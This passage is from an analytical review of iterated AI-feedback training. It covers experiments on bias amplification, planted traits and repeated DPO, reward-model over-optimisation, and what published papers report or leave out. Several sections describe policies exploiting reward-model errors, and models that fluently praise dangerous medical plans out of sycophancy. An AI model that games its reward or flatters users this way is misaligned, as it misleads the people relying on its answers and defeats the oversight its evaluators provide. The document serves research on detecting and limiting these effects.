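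Srivastava and colleagues also used the build as the unit of analysis when they tested whether self-optimisation helped. Their permutation test randomly reassigns the labels "on" and "off" among the builds for each task and counts how often the reassigned labels produce a difference as large as the real one. One of the six combinations of model and software, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, lost 8.3 points with optimisation on (95% interval −16.3 to −0.3), but the effect was no longer significant after the Holm correction for multiple comparisons.

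The permutation test also sets a minimum number of runs. With three runs per arm, there are 20 ways to assign the labels, so a two-sided p-value cannot fall below 0.10 however large the effect. The lowest possible p-value is 0.03 with four runs per arm and 0.008 with five. Srivastava and colleagues could use three builds per condition because they combined seven tasks.

The point where repeated runs branch off also matters. Roe and colleagues took supervised fine-tuning runs in which a trait had grown and repeated them ten times with new random seeds. When the repetitions reused the first model trained to have the trait, growth recurred in 5 of 10 runs for sycophancy and in none for superstitious optimism. When they retrained that first model as well, growth recurred in none for either trait. Repetitions that share a starting model also share its chance features, so describing the loop in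 general requires repeating it from the beginning.

### How many rounds

To establish that increments are growing, a team has to estimate the average change from one increment to the next. If each increment in a run has an independent random error with standard deviation $\tau$, the standard error of that estimate after $M$ rounds is

$$\text{SE}=\tau\sqrt{\frac{12}{M(M^2-1)}}$$

It falls quickly as rounds are added:

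| Rounds | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 2 | $1.41\,\tau$ |
| 3 | $0.71\,\tau$ |
| 4 | $0.45\,\tau$ |
| 5 | $0.32\,\tau$ |
| 7 | $0.19\,\tau$ |

In the compounding example, increments of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 grow by an average of 0.25 per round. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.2 and the increments do not grow with a frozen judge. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the team needs about 20 runs per arm if each run has two rounds, five if it has three, and two if it has four. Two runs per arm are too few to estimate the noise, so a more realistic minimum is five runs per arm, each with three or four rounds. If the team excludes the first round because that is when the bias enters the policy, each run needs one more round.

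### A threshold fixed in advance

With several features, rounds and scales to choose from, a team can nearly always find a series that seems to accelerate. Fixing the decision rule before the runs prevents this. Roe and colleagues give an explicit one. If $\Delta_j$ is the change in the trait score by cycle $j$, measured from the model first trained to have the trait, a run counts as amplification when

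$$\max_{j\ge 4}\Delta_j\ge 15$$

on a scale of 100 points. They chose 15 to stay above the noise between runs of their scoring procedure. Starting at cycle 4 excludes brief early jumps.

However, taking the maximum over several cycles makes it more likely that a configuration passes the threshold by chance. If an unchanged loop's scores have a standard deviation of 6 points, a single cycle passes by chance 0.6% of the time, but the highest of five independent cycles does so 3% of the time. A sweep of 200 configurations would then produce about six false cases. Repeating the apparent successes with new seeds, as Roe and colleagues did for four of theirs, guards against this.

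A team can set its own threshold from a pilot in which it repeats one configuration several times. Five pilot runs give only a rough idea of the noise. If their standard deviation is 0.2, the true value could plausibly be between 0.12 and 0.57, and a cautious threshold allows for this uncertainty. The written rule should also specify the feature, the scale, the deciding round, the number of seeds and when training stops. Choosing each run's best checkpoint afterwards would make the number of rounds in each arm depend on the results.

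### Objections to comparison runs

The most obvious obstacle is the amount of compute required. Six versions of a four-round loop, with five seeds each, make 120 rounds of training. Stranges and Yang report about 200 hours on three high-end GPUs for their models. If each model took that long, running five seeds for each of the fixed, moving and random judges would take 9,000 GPU-hours.

A team can avoid much of this by working in stages. It can start with crossed evaluation, which needs no training. If the results indicate that the judge has changed, the team can then run the updated and frozen judges with five seeds each. The two versions are identical until the judge first changes, so they can share round 1. Running both for four rounds then takes 35 rounds of training across all seeds. The other controls are worth running only if the bias grows. Small models also reduce the computation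 needed. Wolf and colleagues used a policy with 410 million parameters and ran eight seeds for most conditions, though limited computing power held one condition to four. Small models may not behave like large ones in this respect, so the team should repeat at least the main comparison at full size.

Others object that a fixed reference has biases of its own. If the reference overrates every answer equally, the error cancels when the team compares two runs. A reference that favours long answers is more of a problem because it gives extra credit to whichever run produces longer ones. When a gold model both labels the training data and measures the outcome, as in the work of Wolf and colleagues, its own biases cannot show up as errors. Using one reference to label and another to score reduces this risk. For features such as length, the team can count words instead of relying on a judge.

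The most serious objection is that the frozen judge's errors may change as the policy's answers become unfamiliar, and that it may stop distinguishing between answers that are all better than anything it saw in training. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) reports a result of this kind. In that system, one model writes hard tasks, a second answers them and a reward model judges the answers. With a frozen judge, performance kept pace with the full system for three rounds and then levelled off. It ended 1.7 points below the full system on tasks with checkable answers and 4.4 points below it on open-ended ones.

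Chu and colleagues conclude that the policy had reached the limit of what the frozen judge could evaluate. That is plausible, especially for the tasks with checkable answers. The open-ended benchmarks rely on AI judges, so part of the larger gap there could reflect a style those judges score highly. The updated judge was also not a reliable standard. It learned partly from pairs in which an answer assembled from subtasks was labeled better than a direct answer. When Claude Opus 4.8 compared the two answers, its choice matched the label for only 21% of pairs in the first round, and for most pairs only from the fourth round on.

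If a frozen judge stops giving useful scores, the policy's bias may level off because the scores no longer favor any kind of answer. A comparison with the updated judge would then exaggerate the effect of updating. Reporting the frozen judge's tie rate and score spread in every round shows when this begins. The team can also add a third arm, in which they retrain a judge each round on the policy's current answers, using labels from people or a gold model. This judge keeps up with the policy without learning from its own verdicts. If the bias grows with the self-updated judge but not with this one, an outdated frozen judge cannot be the explanation.

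## What experiments over several rounds have found

Published experiments on repeated training seem to disagree. Ren and colleagues argue that a training loop is bound to enlarge the biases a model starts with. Roe and colleagues planted traits in language models, trained the models repeatedly on their own output, and found that the traits mostly persisted or faded. Wolf and colleagues found that over-optimisation, in which a policy exploits errors in its reward model, shrank over four rounds. Much of the disagreement arises because the loops differ, for example in where each round starts and whether new labels come from outside the loop.

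### The argument that loops must amplify

Cognitive scientists developed iterated learning as a model of how languages evolve. A learner sees examples of a language, guesses the rule behind them and produces new examples for the next learner. Over many generations, the language comes to reflect what learners find natural. Ren and colleagues treat each round of training a language model as one generation.

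In their model, a hypothesis $h$ is a rule or habit that determines how prompts lead to answers, such as "write concisely". The prior $P_0(h)$ is how strongly a learner favours each hypothesis before it sees any examples. In generation $t$, the learner reads the previous generation's examples $d_{t-1}$, updates its beliefs and picks a hypothesis $h_t^*$:

$$P(h\mid d_{t-1})\propto p(d_{t-1}\mid h)\,P_0(h),\qquad h_t^*=\arg\max_{h\in\mathcal H_{\text{eff}}}P(h\mid d_{t-1})$$

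It then writes new examples that follow $h_t^*$. The set $\mathcal H_{\text{eff}}$ contains the hypotheses that survive some test, such as ranking by a judge. The argument has five premises:

1. Every generation starts from the same prior.
2. Each learner updates by Bayes' rule on examples from the generation before.
3. Each learner adopts the single most probable hypothesis.
4. The test removes unsuitable hypotheses and leaves the order of the others alone.
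5. The chain runs for enough generations.

Ren and colleagues conclude that the learners eventually put all their probability on one hypothesis. Among the hypotheses that pass the test, this one is at a stationary point of the prior, such as a local peak. A slight initial preference therefore becomes a fixed habit unless the test rules it out. Their proof compares the chain of learners with expectation-maximisation, a standard algorithm that alternates between estimating hidden quantities and refitting a model.

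This invented example shows how much the result depends on the learner adopting the most probable hypothesis. Suppose a model has either a padding habit, which makes 70% of its answers long, or a concise habit, which makes 30% long. The prior probability of the padding habit is 60%. The first model has the concise habit, and each later model sees two answers from the one before. The table shows the probability that a model has the padding habit.

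| How a learner picks its habit | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The most probable one | 51% | 71% | 80% | 85% |
| At random, in proportion to probability | 44% | 56% | 59% | 60% |

Learners exaggerate the prior if they pick the most probable habit, but converge to it if they pick at random. The second result agrees with older theory, summarised in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024), that a chain of Bayesian learners converges towards the prior they share. Even in the first row, two short answers can always switch the chain back, so padding never takes over completely and the guarantee of full convergence is an idealisation.

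The number of examples also matters. If each model in the invented case saw 20 answers instead of two, the chance that a concise model's successor would pad its answers would fall from 51% to 5%. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), which tests the theory by fine-tuning models on ordinary text, passes 50,000 passages from each generation to the next. According to the paper, passing on this much text slows bias amplification but doesn't eliminate it.

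The assumption that learners share a prior fits a policy that is reset each round, but not one that keeps training from weights changed in earlier rounds. Ren and colleagues accept that practical algorithms may not meet all their assumptions, but expect the general trends to hold. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the effect of mixing learners with different biases as an open question, which is relevant to loops that combine several models. The 2024 paper on eliciting priors also points out that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners.

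### Tests of the argument without training

Ren and colleagues first tested the theory by putting examples in the prompt, without changing any weights. In one task, a model had to work out which of five objects could switch on a light. The model wrote down a rule and made new examples from it, and a fresh copy of the model inferred a rule from those examples. To create a bias, the researchers named one object "screen" and added an instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment, which made rules in which the screen was "off" more likely from the start.

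Some runs only passed examples along. Others used an external program to check each proposed rule against the original examples, so that the model could revise it.

| Model | Correct predictions out of 8: no check | With check | Biased final rule: no check | With check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (1106) | 4.8 | 7.7 | 70% | 80% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (0125) | 5.6 | 7.4 | 80% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.4 | 7.5 | 90% | 90% |
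| Mixtral 8x7B | 5.5 | 6.5 | 20% | 30% |

The check made the rules more accurate but did not reduce the bias, because the original examples were consistent with the biased rule. Similarly, a judge that checks facts could remove false answers but leave padded ones, since a padded answer can be correct.

In another test, models invented acronyms and tended to choose common words. Ren and colleagues passed on only acronyms that were not common words, which kept the bias roughly at its starting level. They describe the share of common words as falling below that level, but the final shares they report average 35% over five starting points, compared with 30% at the start.

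### Answer length with an AI annotator

The experiment by Ren and colleagues that comes closest to AI-feedback training used Llama 2 7B and a public set of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. In each round, the model wrote several answers to each prompt, another language model ranked them by helpfulness, and DPO trained the model on the best and worst answers. Each round started with the model from the previous round.

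Answers grew steadily longer and became much longer than those of the model before DPO or of a comparison model trained with ordinary RLHF. When the researchers told the annotator to prefer concise answers, length grew more slowly and GPT-4 still rated the answers as helpful. A stronger instruction to prefer brevity made the answers considerably less helpful.

This is direct evidence that a loop with an AI judge can make answers longer. It is weaker evidence for the theorem, which attributes growth to habits the policy already favours. The annotator may have preferred long answers, and that preference, applied in every round, would also produce steady growth. The effect of the new instruction shows that the annotator's preferences mattered. Some of the extra length may have been useful, since the win rate against the untrained model also rose. However, GPT-4 may itself favour longer answers.

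The comparison with RLHF does not isolate the effect of repetition, because the two methods differ in more than the number of rounds. A single long round of DPO with the same annotator would have been a closer control. The result applies well to loops that use a separate AI judge and continue training the same policy each round, but it cannot show whether bias accumulates or compounds.

### Political slant in GPT-2

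In the GPT-2 experiment by Wang and colleagues, right-leaning articles became more common over the generations even without a judge. The researchers tried three remedies, called Overfitting, Preservation and Accumulation. None stopped the bias from growing, even when it controlled model collapse, the loss of quality and variety that can follow repeated training on synthetic text.

The researchers also traced collapse and political bias to different groups of neurons and concluded that the two have separate causes. If so, a team could keep its model's answers fluent and varied but still miss a growing bias.

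The levelling off at about two-thirds resembles convergence, but the theory of iterated learning does not explain the figure by itself. Before this training, a classifier rated 46.8% of GPT-2's articles as right-leaning. Learners that return to their prior should have moved back towards 46.8%, while those that exaggerate their most common output could have moved past it if right-leaning articles were the most common kind. The experiment didn't test either explanation.

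The result shows that a bias can grow even if nobody ranks the answers, which is relevant to loops with an AI judge. It doesn't show how large that growth would be today, because GPT-2 is a small model from 2019 and news writing is a narrow task.

### Seven planted traits

Roe and colleagues tested the idea on newer models with up to 70 billion parameters. They planted seven traits: mystical bliss, harmful advice, hopelessness, superstitious optimism, sycophancy, pessimism about Nvidia shares, and contempt for humanity. GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers for the trait from 1 to 100. They applied the 15-point rule described earlier, which compares later cycles with the seed model, where they first planted the trait.

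In most of the runs without preference pairs, each cycle trained the initial model afresh to imitate answers or documents written by the latest model. Traits usually persisted or decayed. In the document runs, which covered three traits and four models, only 12 of 270 trials showed amplification.

Growth depended heavily on the amount of data. Superstitious optimism grew with 24 planted examples and 30 or 40 new ones per cycle, but with 26 planted examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. Mystical bliss stayed roughly level with 250 or 1,000 new examples per cycle, and with enough data it lasted at least 20 cycles without growing.

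Chance in small samples could explain part of this pattern. Suppose that 20% of a model's answers show a trait, and that the next model trains on a sample of those answers and shows the trait exactly as often as the sample does. Sampling alone would make that share vary by about 7 percentage points with 30 examples, but by only about 1 point with 1,000. With small samples, the trait can therefore become more or less common from cycle to cycle by chance.

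These results conflict less with the theory of iterated learning than they appear to. The theory predicts growth for habits that the initial model already favours, but the initial model showed little sign of most of the planted traits. The two models in the hopelessness runs, for example, scored only about 2 and 4.5 out of 100 for hopelessness before the researchers planted it. A chain that returns to its initial habits would lose such a trait. An AI judge's preference for length or formatting may not fade this way, because many models write long, formatted answers before the loop begins.

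### What happened with new random seeds

The full set of repeated supervised runs covers more than the two traits mentioned earlier. Growth recurred far more often when Roe and colleagues kept the original seed model.

| Trait | Grew again, same seed model | Grew again, new seed model |
|---|---|---|
| Hopelessness | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hopelessness, continued training | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
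| Mystical bliss | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Superstitious optimism | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Pessimism about Nvidia | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Total | 43 of 170 | 1 of 170 |

Amplification may be more common than the single success in 170 runs suggests. With 14 planted examples of hopelessness, the seed model barely showed the trait. With 16 it showed the trait clearly, and with 18 it showed it strongly. A new seed model therefore often failed to acquire the trait, which left nothing to amplify. The runs that kept the seed model are more relevant to a loop whose model already has a bias. But their 25% success rate isn't a general rate either, because the researchers chose configurations that had already shown growth.

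When a trait grew, the text usually got worse. Some of the superstitiously optimistic models ended up writing almost nothing but lucky emojis, and the hopeless ones repeated apologies. Roe and colleagues argue that this loss of coherence is a natural deterrent, since people would notice it. Sycophancy was an exception, because the sycophantic models still wrote fluently while praising plans to stop taking medication or replace surgery with essential oils. An AI judge that checks for fluency might not penalise such answers, and it might even reward the praise.

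### Continued and reset DPO

Preference training gave a different result, amplifying some traits. Roe and colleagues planted a trait in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, then trained it on 40 to 160 preference pairs per cycle, always favouring the latest model's answers over the initial model's. When each cycle continued from the last cycle's weights, superstitious optimism grew in every main-sweep run that used at least 80 pairs per cycle. Mystical bliss grew strongly, contempt for humanity moderately, and harmful advice hardly at all.

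In the early rounds, trait scores were often close to those of the initial model. A difference too small for the scorer to detect was enough to start the trait's growth. A team that finds no bias after round 1 therefore can't rule out amplification in later rounds.

Resetting the weights before each cycle mostly prevented growth, apart from the one configuration mentioned earlier. A simple rule can account for the difference. Let $e_t$ be the trait's excess over the initial model after cycle $t$, in log-odds, and suppose that one cycle of DPO shifts the trained model by $g$ times the gap between the writers of the chosen and rejected answers. Then

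$$e_{t+1}=(1+g)\,e_t\ \text{ (continued)},\qquad e_{t+1}=g\,e_t\ \text{ (reset)}$$

With $g=0.5$ and a starting excess of 1, three cycles give:

| Policy | Start | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.38 |
| Reset | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The continued policy keeps its old excess and adds to it, while the reset policy has to learn the whole trait again from the pairs. With a reset, the trait grows only if $g$ is above 1, meaning that one cycle of training produces a stronger trait than that of the model it learns from. The only reset configuration that showed growth combined a large dataset with a constant learning rate, so each cycle trained harder than usual. The rule is too simple to be exact, since growth in that configuration stopped after the second cycle.

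Roe and colleagues also found no amplification when they continued training a Qwen3 model on its own documents, without preference pairs. Amplification grew reliably when training continued from the previous round's weights and used pairs that consistently favoured the newer style.

The branching factor, which measures the number of plausible next tokens, rose at first as the trait grew under continued DPO. The models were finding more ways to express the trait, so a team that took rising diversity as a sign that training was going well would have missed the problem. The branching factor fell sharply only in three runs that also lost much of their coherence. In other runs, coherence scores stayed fairly high, but sentences sometimes became very short by the fourth cycle.

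### How far the planted-trait results carry over

In these experiments, a fixed rule rather than an AI judge chose between answers. It always preferred the latest model's answer, even if it was worse. The gap between chosen and rejected answers therefore grows along with the trait, so the trait can compound. A real judge usually compares answers from the same policy, and its preference may be weak or inconsistent and need not strengthen as the policy changes. A frozen judge with a constant preference for longer answers would tend to add a similar push toward length each round, so the bias would accumulate rather than compound.

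The trait scores also have limits, because each trait had only 12 test questions and one AI model scored all the answers. For pessimism about Nvidia, the questions and the scorer measured general caution, because the researchers considered the original belief too narrow to carry over many cycles. That trait accounted for 5 of the 12 cases of growth in the document runs. The datasets were also small compared with the thousands of pairs per round in the Self-Rewarding and Meta-Rewarding experiments.

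Of these results, the effect of a reset carries over best, because it concerns the weights, not the source of the labels. It still needs testing with a judge that ranks answers by quality, since resetting the policy may also discard improvements that a team wants to keep.

### Fresh labels and over-optimisation

Wolf and colleagues studied a loop with a source of correction. In each of four rounds, the policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 prompts. The gold reward model described earlier chose between them, and a much smaller reward model learned from its choices. The policy then trained on the small model's scores using PPO, a reinforcement learning method.

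The researchers measured the gap between the small model's scores and the gold model's, and used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to track how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The KL divergence compares the probabilities two models give to the same answers. In the first round, gold scores became negative once the KL divergence exceeded about 200, while the small model still rated the answers highly. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the initial model kept positive gold scores even at that divergence.

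Over-optimisation therefore shrank but did not disappear. Most of the gain came in the first three rounds. Training the reward model on all the data collected so far worked better than using only the latest data or a sample of fixed size. The larger of two small reward models also did better.

Resetting the policy was again the most robust choice. A continued policy that over-optimised in the first two rounds did not recover, with an average gold score at or below zero in rounds 3 and 4. A reset policy trained on data sampled the same way improved every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure partly to falling entropy, which left the continued policy with too little variety to find better answers. They also tried starting each round from weights between those the previous round started with and those it ended with. Average scores then improved steadily, but badly over-optimised runs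 still did not recover.

Because the gold model was an AI model, the experiment resembles AI feedback with a strong, frozen labeller and a small reward model retrained every round. It suggests that such a loop can match the labeller's preferences, including any biases, more closely over time.

The result carries over poorly to a model that judges itself, because no outside labels correct the judge's mistakes. If an early policy produces answers that its judge overrates, retraining the judge on its own verdicts may preserve the error.

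### A formula for the gain from more rounds

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derived a formula for how much repeated rounds with fresh labels should help. They first measured single rounds of training against small reward models, again with a larger gold model in place of people. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. They found that the gold score follows

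$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ describes the initial gain from training, and $\beta$ describes how quickly over-optimisation reduces it. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in DPO. If a team divides the same total distance into $k$ equal rounds and trains a new reward model on fresh labels for each, every round covers $d/k$. Adding the gains gives

$$k\cdot\frac dk\left(\alpha-\beta\log\frac dk\right)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)+\beta d\log k$$

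The gain from using $k$ rounds is therefore $\beta d\log k$. With invented values of $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0.3$ and $d=10$, the gold score is 3.1 after a single round. Dividing the distance into two rounds raises it to 5.2, into three to 6.4 and into four to 7.3, so each extra round adds less than the one before.

The formula assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that distances add up. Gao and colleagues assumed that distances add up because KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so its square root grew at a roughly constant rate. They did not test the formula over several rounds, and they expect it to fail when rounds become very short. The expression for $R(d)$ has an infinite slope at zero, which would imply unlimited gains from dividing training into ever smaller rounds.

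Because distances add up across rounds, the formula describes a policy that keeps training from one round to the next, the setting where Wolf and colleagues found lasting failure. The two results are compatible if each round moves the policy too far. With the same invented constants, a round raises reward overall if it covers a distance of less than about 28 and lowers it if it goes further. Four rounds of 30 would each lose about 0.6 points. Fresh labels help only if training stops before the policy has exploited the current reward model too heavily. The formula leaves out a further problem, the fall in entropy.

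More rounds do not reduce the part of the loss that Gao and colleagues link to $\alpha$, which includes ordinary noise in the reward model's scores. They give length as an example of another kind of error. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Fresh labels on the policy's new, longer answers can correct this if the labeller does not share the bias.

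The gain of $\beta d\log k$ disappears when the judge is frozen. Four short rounds of training against the same reward model cover the same distance as one long round and exploit the same errors. There is also no reason to expect the gain when the judge learns only from its own verdicts.

### When the measures disagree

A training loop is called performative when a model affects the data that later models learn from. Wolf and colleagues note that iterated RLHF is performative, because each reward model changes the policy and therefore the answers that the next reward model is trained on. Existing theory guarantees steady convergence if a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. Reinforcement learning may not meet this condition, because a slight change in reward can lead to a very different policy.

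A study of self-consuming performative loops, presented at the 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, reported that preference bias grew while gaps between groups narrowed. The same training could therefore count as amplifying or reducing bias, depending on the measure.

When an AI judge provides the feedback, a smaller gap between user groups is no evidence that a bias toward longer answers or a particular opinion has stopped growing. In an invented example, a model starts by giving good answers to 80% of questions from one group and 60% from another. After several rounds, the figures are 66% and 62%, so the gap has shrunk from 20 points to 4, mainly because the first group now gets worse answers. Over the same rounds, the share of all answers that favour one political view has risen from 55% to 70%.

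### Why the results differ

The experiments fit together better when the table separates what each round learned from and where it started.

| Experiment | Training data in each round | Fresh outside labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues, continued DPO | Pairs ranked by another AI model | No | Answers grew longer |
| Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 | The last model's articles | No | Political slant grew, then levelled off |
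| Roe and colleagues, documents, reset | The last model's documents | No | Growth in 12 of 270 trials |
| Roe and colleagues, documents, continued | The model's own documents | No | No growth |
| Roe and colleagues, DPO, continued | Pairs that favour the latest model | No | Growth in most settings |
| Roe and colleagues, DPO, reset | Pairs that favour the latest model | No | Mostly no growth |
| Wolf and colleagues, reset | Pairs ranked by a gold model | Yes | Over-optimisation shrank |
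| Wolf and colleagues, continued | Pairs ranked by a gold model | Yes | No recovery from early over-optimisation |

Imitation does not in itself push bias up or down. A model that copies its predecessor perfectly keeps the same level of bias, and any change comes from sampling noise or from habits that training brings out. Selection through preference pairs, by contrast, pushes the policy towards a feature whenever the preferred answers tend to have more of it. Wang and colleagues' result shows that imitation can still amplify a bias, and the theory of iterated learning suggests looking for this amplification in tendencies the model had from the beginning.

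Starting each round from the previous round's weights lets the effects of selection add up. Fresh labels can correct a reward model that no longer suits the current policy, but they did not fix policies that were already over-optimised. Unlike the other researchers, Wolf and colleagues measured over-optimisation as a gap between two reward models' scores. That gap can shrink while answers become longer or more sycophantic, if the gold model scores such answers highly.

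Many AI-feedback loops use selection, continue from the previous round's weights, and add no new human labels. The two continued DPO experiments without outside labels are the closest match to these loops, and a bias grew in both. Neither experiment measured whether its judge became more biased, as the meta-judge did in the Meta-Rewarding experiment. When one model is both policy and judge, restarting each round from the initial model would affect both roles, because each round's judge would have had only one round of training beyond that model. None of these experiments tested whether that is enough to stop the policy and judge from reinforcing each other's biases.

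## What published papers on iterated training report and leave out

Most of the experiments in the previous section were designed to study bias or over-optimisation, but researchers introducing a training method usually run the loop to raise a model's scores. Readers who want to know what happened to the judge's biases have to infer it from whatever figures the researchers published.

### Eight papers

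The eight papers compared here date from 2024 to 2026, and each describes repeatedly training a model on preferences or verdicts that models produced. They are a convenience sample of well-known methods and recent follow-ups, so the counts below apply only to these eight.

Earlier sections described Self-Rewarding, Meta-Rewarding and RecurSE in detail. DICE, from *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, uses the policy's own log-ratios as the judge's score, recalculated every round. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model for three rounds with a frozen reward model, with and without a penalty on long answers. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AIPO*, used a frozen ranking model called PairRM and changed the DPO loss to limit growth in answer length. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025),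 in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, trained only a judge, which compares answers to questions about images. J-Zero, by Chu and colleagues, trains a task writer, a solver and a judge together.

"Not found" in the table means that no figure turned up, which is weaker than saying that the researchers never measured the item.

| Method | Rounds | Repeated seeds | Judge | Human agreement per round | Labels on current outputs | Length per round | Other named biases | Diversity | Calibration | Comparison runs |
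|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Rewarding | 2 | Not found | Updated | Yes | People, 50 prompts, policy only | Yes | Not found | Not found | Not found | Chosen answers only |
| Meta-Rewarding | 4 | Not found | Updated | Yes | Not found | Yes | Position and high scores, twice | Not found | Not found | No meta-judge; outside judge for one round |
| Length-regularized DPO | 3 | Not found | Frozen | Not found | Not found | Yes | Not found | Not found | Not found | No length penalty; repeated passes over the first data |
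| DICE | 3 | Not found | Updated | Not found | GPT-4o, 500 pairs, round 1 | Round 1 only | Not found | Not found | Not found | Fixed data; prompted judge; no length penalty |
| AIPO | In graphs only | Not found | Frozen | Not found | Not found | In graphs | Not found | Similarity within pairs, once | Not found | Same data in more or fewer rounds |
| VLM judges | 4 | Not found | Updated | Yes, partly AI labels | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Pairs built from answer keys |
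| J-Zero | At least 10 | Not found | Updated | Not found | Claude Opus 4.8, each round | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Frozen judge |
| RecurSE | 200 steps | Not found | Updated | Every 10 steps | Yes, from human-checked rules | Described only | Share of YES verdicts | Not found | Checker's error, every 10 steps | Frozen checker |

Each published series appears to come from a single training run. The papers cover length bias most often, and no round-by-round diversity score was found for any of them. J-Zero and RecurSE each include a run with a frozen judge, but neither seems to pair it with round-by-round measurements of a named bias. That combination could reveal whether bias compounds through the judge.

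Four papers repeatedly compare a judge with human labels, all on fixed test sets. Average scores on such sets can hide a persistent error. For example, on a benchmark of 5,211 pairs, with labels from answer keys or human experts, the judge trained by Lin and colleagues improved from 49.9% to 53.9% accuracy over four rounds. Its accuracy on the safety pairs only went from 31.7% to 32.9%. Guessing would get half of these pairs right, so the low score suggests that the judge consistently prefers the wrong kind of answer, unless the benchmark also counts unusable verdicts as errors.

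### Controls that stop short of bias

Several papers include comparisons that could have separated the effect of repetition from that of longer training, but they were used to study performance. Shen and colleagues split a fixed number of preference pairs into more or fewer rounds, and found that more rounds gave better and more stable results. They conclude that iteration "amplifies the length exploitation issue", but they also attribute the longer answers to the additional training steps. Reporting answer length for each split would help separate these explanations.

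The same paper also shows how much longer answers can get without repeated rounds of training. With PairRM as the judge in both cases, a single pass of DPO on existing answers produced a model whose answers averaged 1,623 characters. A single pass on the model's own answers produced an average of 2,198, which is 35% more. Comparing the first and last models in a loop would count this increase as amplification.

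Liu and colleagues found no significant gain from training on their first dataset for more than one pass, while new rounds raised the win rate. However, that dataset contained other models' answers, so the comparison changes both the source of the answers and the number of rounds. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* reports a similar control, in which a second round on fixed data left one of two models far worse than before training.

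Rounds within a run can also differ in the amount of training. In Meta-Rewarding, Wu and colleagues trained for ten passes over the data in each round and kept the checkpoint from pass 6 in round 1, pass 4 in round 2, and pass 2 in rounds 3 and 4. If a bias grew more slowly in the later rounds, the cause could be convergence or the smaller amount of training. The paper gives these details in its appendix, which makes it more useful than a paper that doesn't say how it chose its checkpoints.

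### Rising win rates and a different evaluator

Readers of papers like these often infer that no bias grew, because win rates rose in every round and the evaluator was a different model from the training judge. A win rate is the share of prompts on which the evaluator picks the policy's answer over a reference model's. Five of the eight papers report win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a version of GPT-4 compares the policy's answers to 805 everyday instructions with answers from GPT-4 Turbo.

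A steady rise may hold only for the rounds in the main results. The main DICE results cover two rounds, in which both starting models improved, and an appendix adds a third:

| Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, length-controlled | 12.7% | 19.0% | 20.7% | 14.0% |
| Zephyr 7B, raw | 10.7% | 17.7% | 20.2% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, length-controlled | 18.2% | 25.1% | 27.6% | 20.6% |
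| Llama 3 8B, raw | 15.5% | 25.8% | 31.0% | 26.2% |

Both models lost most of their length-controlled gains in round 3. The paper suggests that reusing the same prompts in every round caused the fall. It doesn't report how long the round 3 answers were, so a reader can't check whether verbosity contributed.

Using benchmark scores to choose models, settings or stopping points also makes the reported scores more likely to rise across rounds. For their main comparison, Shen and colleagues kept the model with the highest win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult queries, and reported that win rate. Lin and colleagues decided when to stop by watching the same two benchmarks on which they report results. They mention diminishing returns after round 4, so they probably ran later rounds that are missing from their main table. The DICE researchers tuned settings on AlpacaEval 2, but partly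 guarded against this problem by checking that the mix of old and new data they chose on one benchmark also worked best on another.

The evaluator is often not fully independent of the judge used in training. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 as the evaluator, and their judge was a reward model trained on GPT-4's rankings. DICE starts from models trained on UltraFeedback, which it describes as human preferences, but according to Shen and colleagues GPT-4 made the annotations. If GPT-4 favours lists or a confident tone, the judge can learn that bias from GPT-4's labels and pass it to the policy, and a GPT-4 evaluator will then reward it. Unrelated models can share a bias too. In Soumik's tests, described earlier, judges from three different developers favoured formatted text much more often than people did.

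The inference also depends on an unstated premise, that a growing bias would lower the win rate. This fails even with a perfect evaluator, because quality can improve at the same time. Suppose an evaluator penalises padding exactly as much as it harms the reader, and the policy's content improves faster than its padding grows. In log-odds against a fixed opponent:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
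|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the content | −1.0 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| Cost of padding | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Log-odds of a win | −1.0 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Win rate | 27% | 35% | 45% |

The harm from padding grows by 0.2 and then by 0.3, yet the win rate rises in both rounds. Without padding, the win rate would have reached 57%. Its increase shows only that the benefits outweighed the harm for this evaluator.

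The judge's average score is weaker evidence than a win rate. Liu and colleagues report that the average reward for their training answers rose from −6.57 to −5.28 to −4.31, and take this as a sign that the policy was writing better answers. However, the first figure is for answers from the existing dataset, which other models wrote. Only the second and third are for the policy's own answers, so they show a single increase, measured by the same judge whose scores the policy was trained to raise.

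### How far length control repairs the inference

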